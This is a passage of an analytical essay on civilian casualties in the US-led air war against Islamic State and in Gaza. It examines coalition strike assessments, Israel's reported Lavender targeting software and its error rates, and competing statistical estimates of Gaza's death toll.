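| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 | at least 21 |
| Within 600 metres | 65 | 15 | at least 54 |
| All sites, including Iraqi strikes | 103 | about one in five | 75 |

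The total of 75 comes from Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an interview with the two reporters. The coalition said that 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157. The survey's rate of one in five is 31 times as high.

In about a third of the deadly strikes, an ISIS target was close to the victims, and in about half, the reporters could find none nearby. One informant saw a mortar under some trees in Qaiyara and passed on its position. By the time the coalition bombed the spot, ISIS had moved the mortar, and the strike killed five members of a family living there.

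The survey's clearest case of mistaken identity was a deliberate strike in September 2015 on the Mosul homes of two brothers, Basim and Mohannad Razzo. It killed Mohannad, his son, and Basim's wife and daughter. The coalition had intelligence that the houses were an ISIS command centre, probably because ISIS had once briefly occupied a former military facility next door. A drone filmed the property for 95 minutes over three days. Nobody displayed weapons, but the coalition reasoned that ISIS hid its weapons. Men opened a gate for guests, which the coalition considered consistent with a headquarters. The drone recorded no women or children outdoors, but women in ISIS-held Mosul rarely left home, and the drone filmed mostly in the afternoon heat.

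The coalition posted a video of the strike, describing the target as a car-bomb factory. Within six weeks, its staff judged a report of civilian deaths credible, but they left the four dead out of the public total for more than a year. A spokesman called the omission "an administrative oversight". Investigators later found no carelessness and judged the targeting process sound. They could not review the drone footage, which had been lost because of an equipment error. An army lawyer offered Basim Razzo $15,000, which he refused.

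### Can three places stand for the whole war?

The thirty strikes are a small sample and were not randomly selected. If they had been, six deadly strikes would be compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 39%, and even 8% is about 12 times the coalition's rate. The rate also varied a lot between places. In Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes were deadly, which implies that only about one in eight were deadly in the other two areas combined.

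Khan and Gopal consider their figure conservative. They left out west Mosul, where the bombing may have killed the most civilians, and everything after December 2016, when the coalition let more ground commanders call in strikes. Shura was largely empty during the heaviest bombing. Gopal also told Airwars that the coalition had unusually good informants in the area, through a tribe with long-standing American ties. He said the survey missed children of ISIS members because their families had fled or were in camps.

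These are good reasons to expect higher rates in other towns, but all three areas were built-up. The coalition's 14,000 strikes presumably included many on vehicles and fighting positions in open country, where a bomb is less likely to kill a bystander. The rate of one in five and the multiple of 31 are therefore weak evidence about the whole air war.

The official rate also depends on whether it is calculated per strike or per engagement. A coalition "strike" could mean one bomb on one vehicle or dozens of bombs on a compound. Central Command divided 178 credible reports up to August 2017 by 53,948 "engagements" and got 0.33%. Dividing by the 26,026 strikes in the same announcement gives 0.68%.

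The survey's strongest finding, which requires no extrapolation, is that the coalition had acknowledged none of the 21 deaths at the 30 sites that its own analysts matched to its strikes. More than a month before publication, the reporters sent the coalition names, photographs and witnesses' contact details for the deaths near its logged strikes. Three weeks after publication, they had received no response about any of these deaths.

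### What 1,311 assessments show about the causes

Khan's 2021 articles combined the 1,311 Pentagon files with visits to almost 100 sites in Iraq and Syria. In 35 of the cases that the military had accepted as credible, it was possible to find the exact place and speak to survivors or witnesses. The causes looked different on the ground:

| Factor | Pentagon's credible cases | Sites visited |
|---|---|---|
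| Mistaking civilians for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of cases, nearly a third of casualties |
| Failing to detect civilians | a fifth of cases | 37% of cases, nearly three-quarters of casualties |
| Civilians entering the target area after launch | more than half of cases, 10% of casualties | not given |
| Secondary explosions | nearly a third of casualties | half of casualties |

The categories overlap, and 17% of 35 sites is only about six strikes, so the percentages from the ground are rough. Still, the direction of the difference makes sense, because video shows the crew when somebody walks into the frame seconds before impact, and the crew reports it. If the crew has mistaken a farmer for a fighter, the video appears to show a successful strike. Larry Lewis, who studied the assessments for a 2018 Joint Chiefs of Staff review, and a colleague predicted in a dissenting footnote that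 the military would systematically undercount misidentifications because it had few troops on the ground. Lewis told Khan that almost all his findings from the files were missing from the final review.

Some of the mistakes resemble those at Uruzgan. In a Syrian village, operators mistook white bags that most likely held cotton for bags of ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of explosives. In Ramadi, an "unknown heavy object" that a man was dragging into a building was a child. Reviewers in Qatar recognised the child on a 62-inch screen after the strike.

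Villagers at Tokhar, in northern Syria, had spent every night for a month in four houses on the edge of the hamlet, away from the fighting. In July 2016 a special operations task force took them for ISIS fighters gathering for an attack, bombed three sites and reported 85 fighters dead. The military later accepted that between seven and 24 civilians "intermixed with the fighters" might have died. Khan documented the names of the dead house by house and found that more than 120 civilians had been killed.

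Deliberate strikes had more checks, but officers could overrule a correct objection. In March 2016 the coalition planned to bomb a suspected chemical-weapons plant in Mosul, partly on information from a captured ISIS operative. Surveillance had recorded ten children playing near the target. Officers classified them as "transient", or only passing through, and concluded that a night strike would not harm them. A representative of USAID, the American aid agency, argued that parents in a war zone would not let children wander far, so the families probably lived there. The officers dismissed her objection, and the strike killed 21 members of an extended family who had gathered for dinner.

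The computer estimates could fail for the same reason. In 2015 planners reworked an attack on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, until their model predicted no civilian deaths. The Dutch air force, which was to drop the bombs, would not carry out a strike with a higher estimate. But the planners had not counted the displaced families living in abandoned buildings around the factory. The strike set off a huge secondary explosion, and as many as 70 people died.

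None of the 1,311 files contains a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action, though there is a "possible violation" of the rules of engagement in one, over the procedure for identifying a target. The military recommended full investigations in fewer than 12% of the credible cases, and in many cases the command that had approved a strike also assessed it. Urban said that an honest mistake, made with the best available information, was not in itself a reason for discipline, and that a strike's legality depends on what the attackers could reasonably have known at the time. That legal standard is fair, but applying it requires an investigation, and the military rarely held one. The files cover fewer than half the known assessments, so discipline may have followed in other cases.

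### The coalition's total and Airwars' range

The coalition has confirmed 1,475 civilian deaths in 368 incidents, according to the current figures on Airwars' *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* page. Airwars estimates between 8,264 and 13,360 deaths, roughly six to nine times as many. Both counts include a small number of incidents after 2019.

Airwars collects local news, social media posts, reports by other monitoring groups and official statements, and updates its assessments when new sources appear. Its *Methodology* defines the grades that Airwars gives incidents. "Confirmed" means that an armed force has accepted responsibility. "Fair" requires at least two credible sources and likely or confirmed military action nearby on that date. A "weak" case has a single source. In a "contested" case, sources disagree over who carried out the attack or whether it harmed civilians. Airwars discounts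 an incident if evidence shows that the dead were fighters, that another force was probably responsible, or that probably no civilians were harmed.

| Grade | Incidents | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | 1,561 | 8,264–13,360 |
| Weak | 435 | 2,397–2,821 |
| Contested | 784 | 7,879–12,584 |
| Discounted | 229 | 693–1,076 |
| All allegations | 3,009 | 19,233–29,841 |

Airwars' estimate uses only the first row, so it leaves out more than half the deaths that local sources blamed on the coalition.

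Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, called such estimates "vastly inflated" in September 2017. He argued that outside groups could not make the coalition's detailed assessments and often relied on "scant information phoned in or posted by questionable sources". He had a point that these groups lacked the coalition's access to intelligence, and two local reports can repeat the same rumour. The contested category is so large partly because several air forces were bombing the same country.

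Remote monitoring can also miss deaths. In Qaiyara, Khan and Gopal recorded two children, aged eight and five, whose deaths appeared in no public database. Woods thought Airwars might be significantly undercounting in Iraq because local reporting there was weak. The Intercept reported in *Coalition Airstrikes in Raqqa Killed at Least 1,600 Civilians* (2019) that Amnesty International and Airwars had together counted at least 1,600 civilian deaths from coalition strikes in Raqqa, more than ten times the American figure.

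The ground checks suggest that most of the gap between the coalition's total and Airwars' comes from incidents that the coalition rejected or never assessed. About 37% of the credible cases in Khan's files began with a ground investigation by journalists or a monitoring group, and in those the official death tolls roughly matched the outside ones. In the rest, Khan found nearly twice as many deaths as the military had accepted. But even doubling the coalition's whole total would give fewer than 3,000 deaths, far below Airwars' minimum, so undercounting in the accepted cases cannot explain most of the gap. Some reports of the rejected or unassessed incidents are probably false or describe another air force's strikes, but the rejected cases that reporters and researchers checked on the ground include many real deaths.

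The coalition sometimes used outside evidence. It repeatedly asked Airwars for coordinates and other details, but Airwars complained that officials then ignored many of its answers, according to Responsible Statecraft's *In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths went* (2022). In its 2023 report, the coalition accepted four cases, two of them from Airwars. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the American air forces in the region, told Khan and Gopal that finding the truth would take "a combination of both" the view from the air and conversations with people on the ground.

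### The 2022 plan and its dismantling

On 27 January 2022, a month after Khan's articles, defence secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. He wanted a centre of excellence, standard ways to collect and learn from data on civilian harm, and better responses to victims, including public acknowledgment and condolence payments (InterAction, *Civil Society Guidance for the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, 2022). The finished plan contained more than a hundred actions, scheduled by financial year, according to CIVIC and the Stimson Center (2024).

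*U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, a RAND assessment by Lewis, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, found that the Pentagon had not fully carried out most of the recommendations in the 2018 review, according to CIVIC's *Statement for the Record*. The assessment also concluded that the department was "not adequately organized, trained, or equipped" to deal with civilian harm, as the Indian magazine Frontline reported.

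In December 2023 the Pentagon turned the plan's aims into standing policy for the whole department. CJTF-OIR's *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024) lists what commands now had to publish, including the status of unfinished reviews and separate figures for deaths, injuries and property damage. It attributes three of the four cases closed that autumn to American or coalition action and the fourth to other forces. In the 2023 report, the coalition had accepted only four of the 20 cases it decided on their merits. These numbers are too small to show that the new policy made reviewers more willing to believe allegations, and the campaign was much quieter by then.

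The centre of excellence had little time before the 2025 cuts that Turse reported, which also ended its database of civilian harm records. Central Command, whose forces went on to strike Iran in 2026, also lost civilian-harm staff. The loss of the database matters because the forms used in the ISIS war had no specific boxes for the causes of an error, and the military never analysed them together. Khan found the patterns only by reading thousands of pages. The AI assistant that the centre began developing might read those pages much faster, but it would depend on the same strike logs and videos. Faster reading would not fix the main reasons the military rejected true reports in the ISIS war, which were incorrect logs, footage that was too short and a lack of site visits.

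Britain, one of the coalition's main partners, has similar gaps. According to Airwars, its defence ministry found in an April 2026 review that it lacked adequate systems to track and investigate civilian harm, and recommended using more open-source intelligence.

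## Lavender: scoring the men of Gaza

According to Israeli intelligence officers, targeting in Gaza could begin with software giving a score to a man nobody was watching. In the war on Islamic State, it had often begun with a person noticing something, such as a mortar under some trees.

Israel went to war in Gaza after Hamas, the armed group that governed the territory, led an attack on 7 October 2023 that killed about 1,200 people. Six months later, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) revealed a program of that name that rated almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant. Six intelligence officers who had worked with such software during the war described it anonymously to Yuval Abraham, who published his report in the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. The Israeli military disputes much of the officers' account.

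### Three programs with different jobs

News reports often run Lavender together with two other programs, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?", although the three do different work:

| Program | What it deals with | What the operator receives | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) | Buildings and other structures | A recommended place to strike | The building has a new use or new occupants |
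| Lavender | People | A score, and a list of everyone above a threshold | A civilian's data resembles a militant's |
| Where's Daddy? | People already on the list | An alert that a marked man is at home | He has lent his phone, or has left again |

Gospel serves a targeting directorate of several hundred soldiers and analysts, which the military created to build up a bank of targets before a war because it had run short of them in the past. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the directorate pools drone footage, intercepted messages and records of people's movements, which the software can process much faster than analysts can. When the bank ran low in Gaza, Gospel could quickly generate hundreds more targets, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald.

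The demand for targets came from the top of the government. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved. By 10 November the army had announced 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That total includes targets of every kind and origin, so it doesn't show how many came from software.

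### From known members to a score

In 2021 an Israeli officer writing as "Brigadier General Y.S." published a book that called for a machine to produce targets in wartime and remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving them. Abraham identified him as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer listed features that could raise a person's rating, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving often. SKYNET's analysts had also treated swapped handsets as suspicious. But people with no ties to any armed group also lose phones and move from house to house when their territory is bombed.

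By the officers' account, Lavender learned from data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and then searched the rest of the population for the same features. It scored people from 1 to 100. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (June 2026), the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak identify the method as positive-unlabelled learning.

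Positive-unlabelled learning uses confirmed examples of only one kind, whereas ordinary classification software learns from examples of both, such as emails that people have sorted into spam and genuine mail. The known militants are the "positives", and everyone else is "unlabelled", a mixture of civilians and undiscovered militants. The software finds what distinguishes the known militants and ranks everyone else by resemblance to them. Whether a high-scoring person is an undiscovered militant or a civilian who lives like one cannot be determined from the training data. To find out how often the software is wrong, somebody has to independently investigate a sample of the people it has marked.

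The score alone does not determine who is a target either, because someone has to choose the threshold above which people go on the list. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the list peaked at 37,000 people, and that the number changed with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the software began to flag police officers and members of civil defence, Gaza's rescue service.

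Moving the threshold also changes how accurate the list is, so an error rate measured at one threshold does not apply at another. Suppose a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, of whom 10% are not militants. Lowering it adds 17,000 people with weaker scores, of whom 30% are not militants. The longer list contains 7,100 errors out of 37,000, or 19%.

### What the 10% figure can mean

The best-known number about Lavender is its reported error rate of about 10%. Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the software had selected. They judged about 90% of the selections correct, and the military then approved the software's sweeping use.

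Later writers have repeated the figure in vaguer terms. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and state repression, calls it a "10% identification error margin", which could mean at least two things. It could be the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, in which case a list of 37,000 contains 3,700 errors. It could also be a false-positive rate, the share of all non-members whom the software marks. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, around half of them children, which leaves some 500,000 men outside the armed groups. Wrongly marking 10% of those men would produce 50,000 errors, more than the total number of people on the list.

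Only the first reading is possible for a list of that size. It is also the one that fits the check, since the staff sampled people whom Lavender had already selected. In the terms used for SKYNET, the reported precision was 90%, and the corresponding false-positive rate is 3,700 out of 500,000, or about 0.7%. That rate is some 90 times worse than the best in the NSA's test. But militants were much more common among Gaza's men than couriers were among Pakistan's phone users, so the list would still be far more precise than SKYNET's could have been, and a precision of 90% is not absurd.

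It is less certain than it sounds, however. For a random sample of *n* people with an observed error rate *p*, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The exact size of the sample is not public. If it had 300 people and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error would be 3.4 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be from 6.6% to 13.4%, or between about 2,400 and 5,000 wrongly marked people on a list of 37,000. This range accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the staff judged every sampled person correctly and that the list had not changed since the sample was taken.

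A list of 37,000 that is 90% right contains 33,300 real members, so the armed groups must have had at least that many, by whatever definition the checkers used. If a stricter definition gave only 25,000 fighters, at least 12,000 people on the list, about a third, would not be fighters, even if Lavender had found every fighter.

None of these numbers is a count of people killed by mistake, because the military did not attack everyone on the list.

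### Errors the check would not find

The staff checked whether the people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, but the legal test is narrower. The Israeli military told The Guardian that members of Hamas's military wing are lawful targets, as are people taking a direct part in the fighting. Hamas also ran a government that employed policemen, clerks and rescue workers. One of Abraham's sources asked whether a man who helped Hamas without a salary, or who had left years ago, counted as an operative. A checker who answered yes would record Lavender's result as correct, so the 10% error rate would not include the case.

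A source who had worked with the data scientists behind Lavender told Abraham that they also used the term "Hamas operative" loosely when they trained the software, and included civil defence workers among the examples. Rescue workers talk to police and local officials, keep odd hours and drive towards explosions. Software trained on their data will give higher scores to other people who do those things. If the people checking the sample also counted civil defence workers as Hamas, they would have marked the software's mistakes as correct.

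Phones cause a different kind of error. A file may correctly link a number to a militant, but someone else may have the phone on the day of the strike. B. said militants often gave a phone to a son, an older brother or somebody else, who was then bombed at home with it, and that this caused most of Lavender's mistakes. Another source said people in Gaza changed phones constantly during the war, lost them, or handed them to friends and wives. A check of the files in October would not have caught a handover in November. The drone crews who targeted phones in Afghanistan had the same problem, but at least some of them watched the person for a while before firing.

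The sources also said the software sometimes confused a man with a militant who had the same name and nickname, or marked a militant's relatives because their calls resembled his. A careful reviewer could find many of these mistakes by opening the file.

### Twenty seconds and a man's voice

According to the officers, before the war the military would set out to kill a named man in his home only if he was a senior commander, and analysts had to build the case against each one. After 7 October it extended this practice to every member of the military wings, including the most junior. There were far too many of them for analysts to build a case against each one.

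The sources said that once the sample had shown 90% accuracy, they no longer had to examine why Lavender had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The reasoning was that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list must be a mistake. Listening to the target's voice on a phone call was enough for this check. The officer approved dozens of targets a day and felt that he had "zero added value" apart from being a stamp of approval. At 20 seconds per target, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

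Checking that the target is male catches few errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 marked people were marked by mistake, and 20 of those 100 are women. Removing the women leaves 80 errors among 980 people, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 8%. A civilian man would pass every time, as would a militant's brother who had borrowed the militant's phone, since his voice is also male.

According to the sources, the military had decided in advance that the software was accurate enough and told officers to rely on it. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one source said. This is a different problem from automation bias, and better training in how to question a computer would not have solved it, because the officers had been instructed not to question it.

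The 20 seconds are one officer's description of his own routine, not a measured average. Other officers may have taken longer, and approval still depended on a separate estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill.

### The family in the house

Once a man was on the list, Where's Daddy? tracked him and alerted an officer when he went home. The sources said the military preferred to strike men at home because they were easier to find there than at a military position. It usually attacked at night, when their families were also home.

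Two of the sources said that in the first weeks the military allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and that on several occasions it had accepted more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. The limits rose and fell during the war. International law requires attackers to weigh the civilian harm they expect from each strike against its military advantage. A single limit for all junior militants would largely replace that judgment, since the advantage of killing one may be large or negligible.

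The estimate of how many people were in the house could also be poor. According to Abraham, software reduced the number who had lived there before the war by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. If that share was half, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five. But the people who fled one house moved into another. A source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. Planners at Hawija in 2015 had similarly missed the displaced people around the car-bomb factory.

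Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing, and sometimes the target was not in the house. One officer said he had often taken part in such attacks. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Lavender, Gospel, Where's Daddy? and a fourth tool, which used phone data to monitor the evacuation of areas, and found that all four relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Abraham's sources said that the military had stopped targeting junior militants in their homes on a mass scale by the spring of 2024, partly under American pressure. By then so many houses were in ruins and so many people displaced that software for finding a man at home had also become much less useful.

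### What the military says Lavender is

In its reply to The Guardian, which had published the officers' accounts alongside +972, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied having any artificial intelligence system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" about militants, and was not a list of people approved for attack. The IDF said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definition, and that it assessed expected civilian harm separately for each strike. It denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

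In June, a fuller statement from the IDF (2024) described Lavender as a general-purpose database and both Lavender and Gospel as aids to intelligence analysts. Wood and colleagues note that Israel has likened Lavender to a glorified Excel sheet.

Parts of the IDF's response can fit the officers' account. A database can include scores, and a list of suspects is not a list of approved targets until someone approves them, even if approval takes 20 seconds. The officers also described what they did, which may differ from what the IDF says its directives require. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, compares the two accounts and notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

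The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with the evidence. In April 2024 The Guardian reported on a video of a senior Unit 8200 officer speaking at a Tel Aviv University conference about a year earlier. He explained how his team took the known members of a group, used machine learning to rank other people by their similarity to them, and set a threshold. He called it "magic powder" and said that the military had used it in Gaza in 2021. He did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people made the decisions, but the method he described predicts who belongs to an armed group. He gave the talk before anybody had accused the military of misusing such a system.

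### What came out after 2024

Other newspapers found their own sources. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, The Washington Post learned that senior Israeli officers disputed the quality of intelligence from AI and whether its recommendations got enough scrutiny. This supports the officers' complaint about cursory checks, but not the figure of 20 seconds.

In the same month The New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The IDF (2025) replied that such reports were inaccurate or lacked context, and that the military had been fighting off an invasion by thousands of militants. The figure of 20 civilians matches the one Abraham's sources gave for strikes on junior militants.

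An Israeli intelligence officer gave the Associated Press a more detailed example of a data error in February 2025. The only evidence against several people was a spreadsheet in their files titled "finals" in Arabic. It was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 school students. The officer noticed the mistake because he opened the document. If he had only listened for a male voice, he would have approved at least half of the students as targets.

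The largest new body of testimony is *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that opened at the Venice film festival in September 2026 and is named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, explain that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers, and had already published some of the testimony in news reports. Because some of the testimony is not new and the same journalist found and questioned the soldiers, the film does not independently confirm the 2024 article.

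*Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, a Reuters report (Balmer, 2026), includes some new details from officers, who said that data from thousands of hacked phones fed the targeting system and that the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone would be enough to trigger an air strike. Those words are better evidence that a man is at home than his phone's location is, but a listener would also know that a child is there with him. Abraham told Reuters that the expected civilian toll of a strike was sometimes as high as 500.

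*Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) sets out the IDF's seven-point response of 1 October. The IDF said it had never planned or approved a strike in Gaza that it expected to kill anything close to 500 civilians. It denied that its directives had ever given "automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior militant or 200 for a senior commander. It also said that artificial intelligence had "never independently selected targets" and that Lavender was a database that assisted analysts.

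The point about fixed numbers does not fully answer the allegation. An order can cap the number of civilians an officer may put at risk on his own authority and still leave him to decide whether a given strike is worth that risk. Such a cap would not be automatic authorisation, but in practice the difference depends on whether he stops to decide, and the officers said they hardly did.

The IDF's wording on AI is also narrower than in 2024, when it denied using any system that predicts who is a militant. In these seven points it denied only that such a system chooses targets by itself, which the six officers had never alleged. They had complained that people approved the software's choices almost without checking them.

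### Anonymous officers against an official denial

The IDF's main objection is to the witnesses. In its first reply to the film, it argued that nobody could verify whether they had served in the military, or in what role. i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) also complains that the film's accounts lack dates, places, casualty figures and documents. This criticism is fair, because outsiders cannot match the testimony to a particular strike, as they could with the Uruzgan transcript or Khan's Pentagon files, and so cannot check it against what happened.

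The military also argues that the witnesses saw too little of the targeting process. A military official told i24NEWS (2026) that targeting has seven stages and that all the interviewees served in the first and had no access to the rest. If so, this would matter a great deal for their claims about how many civilians died, because an intelligence officer may remember an early estimate of 20 civilians without knowing that planners later chose a smaller bomb or waited for the family to leave.

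It matters much less for Lavender. By the IDF's account, "authorized intelligence officers" identify the targets, and operational staff plan and approve the strikes. An intelligence officer is therefore well placed to describe how targets were identified. The later stages, as the IDF describes them, deal with weapons, timing and harm to bystanders. The IDF has not described any new check at those stages on whether the man is a militant. If there is none, a civilian whom intelligence had wrongly identified would go through them as a lawful target.

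Some of the claims are also better supported than others. It is close to certain that the military scored people by their resemblance to known militants, because a serving officer described the method in public. Several officers said that review was often hasty in the first weeks, and separate reporting on the dispute inside the military supports this. The evidence for the 10% and the 37,000 is weaker, since both rest on what a few people remembered of internal figures.

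Only the military's records would show the threshold on each date, the results of the October 2023 sample and how long analysts kept each file open. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded in 2024 that nobody could fully judge the reports unless the IDF gave access to its systems. The IDF updated its public statement on Lavender and Gospel on 19 October 2026 but has still not published an error rate for either.

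## Who was killed in Gaza: the army's figures and independent counts

Without a published error rate for Lavender, people who argue about Israel's targeting often use the death toll instead. They tend to mix up two disputes, one over how many people have died in Gaza and the other over how many of them were fighters. Researchers have made good progress on the total, but the number of fighters is much less certain because Gaza's official count does not separate them from civilians.

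### The health ministry's list

The official death toll from Gaza's health ministry reached 74,812 on 5 December 2026, according to *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026), a report by the Palestinian state news agency WAFA. Of those, 1,739 died after a ceasefire took effect in October 2025. Rescuers have also recovered 859 bodies, and thousands more are still under rubble or on the roads, so the toll can rise even when nobody has been killed recently.

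The count by Gaza's health ministry starts with bodies identified by staff in hospitals and morgues. The ministry also launched an online survey in which people could report dead relatives. It publishes the names and ages of the dead (Reuters, 2026), and its lists include identity numbers, so outsiders can check them. Epicentre/MSF (2025), the research arm of the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, surveyed the charity's staff and compared the deaths they reported with the ministry's list by identity number, name and date of birth. NPR's *Over 1,000 people killed during Gaza ceasefire, Palestinian authorities say* (2026) describes the ministry's records as detailed and generally regarded abroad as reliable.

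The lists contain errors. *Comparative analysis and evolution of civilian versus combatant mortality ratios* used the ministry's list for the first three weeks of the war and removed entries with duplicate identity numbers, which left 6,745 deaths. Hospital lists do not always give a cause of death, so they may include people who died of a heart attack. Israel objects more broadly that Hamas controls the ministry, and some critics suggest that it inflates the toll for political reasons. In *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, Gómez-Ugarte, Chen, Acosta and colleagues (2025) report that recent studies have found no evidence of systematic over-reporting.

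The ministry is more likely to have missed deaths. Its toll leaves out missing people and those who died of war-related illnesses and accidents (Camino Gonzalez, 2026, *Israel broadly accepts Gaza ministry death toll*).

### Estimating the total from overlapping lists

Capture–recapture is a method for estimating how many people are missing from every list. Suppose one list has the names of 600 dead people, another has 500, and 300 names are on both. The longer list therefore includes 60% of the people on the shorter one. If it also includes 60% of all the dead, the total is 600 ÷ 0.6 = 1,000. As a formula,

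total = (names on list A × names on list B) / names on both lists

The two lists together contain 800 different people, so 200 of the dead are on neither.

The estimate depends on matching names correctly. If spelling differences hid 60 of the 300 matches, the estimate would rise to 1,250. The formula also assumes that people on one list are no more likely than anyone else to be on the other, which is doubtful in a war. Relatives who post an obituary may also be more likely to fill in a survey, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. When a strike kills a whole family, there may be nobody left to do either. With a third list, researchers can compare the overlaps between different pairs and correct for some of this dependence.

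Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) applied the method to deaths from injury up to 30 June 2024. Their three lists were the ministry's hospital and morgue records, its online survey, and obituaries on social media. They removed duplicates and kept only deaths confirmed by relatives, hospitals or morgues. The Journal's *Lancet study indicates deaths from traumatic injuries in Gaza significantly underestimated* (2025) reports their best estimate as 64,260 deaths, with a range of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had counted 37,877.

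LSHTM's *Gaza*, the university's announcement, reports that the ministry missed an estimated 41% of the deaths. The estimate is 70% higher than the ministry's count, and the bottom of its range is 46% higher. Some news reports misinterpreted the 41% figure and said that the true toll was about 40% higher than the ministry's.

Patrick Ball, who had criticised the NSA's test of SKYNET, called the result "a good estimate". Kevin McConway, a statistician at the Open University in Britain, found it "reasonably compelling", partly because the researchers had checked it with three other statistical approaches. The researchers did not include missing people, about 10,000 of whom the United Nations thought were under rubble. Adding them would probably count some deaths twice, since families may already have reported buried relatives as dead.

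A letter to The Lancet in July 2024 gave a much larger figure, 186,000. It projected how many deaths the war might eventually cause, using the rate of indirect deaths in other wars, such as those from disease and lack of health care. Sergio DellaPergola, a demographer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, later criticised the letter for claiming that this many people had already died (Jews for Justice for Palestinians' *No, 100,000 Palestinians haven’t died in Gaza* reprints his article). The figure was actually a projection, though a weak one. Jamaluddine and colleagues thought the method might be inappropriate because people in Gaza had different health problems before the war from those in the comparison countries.

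### The household survey and its critics

Michael Spagat, an economist at Royal Holloway, University of London, led a study that did not use the ministry's records. Israel was letting hardly any outsiders into Gaza, but the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research, a polling organisation, already had staff there, Spagat told DW. In the week from 30 December 2024, they visited 2,000 households and asked which members had been killed. The researchers weighted each person in the sample by the number of people in Gaza that person represented.

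*Gaza deaths in war's first 15 months higher than reported, study says* (Ayyub, 2026) reports a survey-based estimate of 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025. The Gaza health ministry's count at the time was 49,090, which would mean it missed about 35% of violent deaths. The survey also found 16,300 deaths from disease, accidents and other non-violent causes, some of which would have happened without the war.

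The sample covered 9,729 people, each representing more than 200 others. The estimate therefore depends on a few hundred reported deaths, and one unusual group of interviews can change it a lot. In a letter published in June 2026, DellaPergola and the data analyst Mark Zlochin argued that this had happened. *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey* (Steigman 2026) summarises their case, including a concern that families who had split up during the war might have reported the same death twice.

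Zlochin writes in The Jewish Chronicle that one team conducted about 8% of the interviews but recorded around a quarter of the violent deaths. The households it interviewed averaged 3.7 people, compared with 5.5 in Gaza as a whole, and 28% of their members were children, compared with about half. Another team also found unusually small households and many deaths. Zlochin also reports that location records showed interviewers clustering along main roads instead of covering their areas. In one place, the first team recorded deaths in 10 of 20 households, while another team a few buildings away recorded none.

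Spagat and colleagues had noticed the high death count themselves. They found that three of the team's areas were in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families, and acknowledged that leaving the team out would substantially lower their estimate. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that those families were not typical. Excluding the team would make the estimate too low, since bereaved families in shelters are part of the population too.

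Zlochin calculates that excluding both teams cuts the estimate of 75,200 by more than a fifth, which brings the ministry's count within the margin of error. If the cut is only slightly more than a fifth, the estimate is still almost 60,000, about 20% above the ministry's count. His criticism casts doubt on the original estimate but gives no reason to think that the ministry exaggerated.

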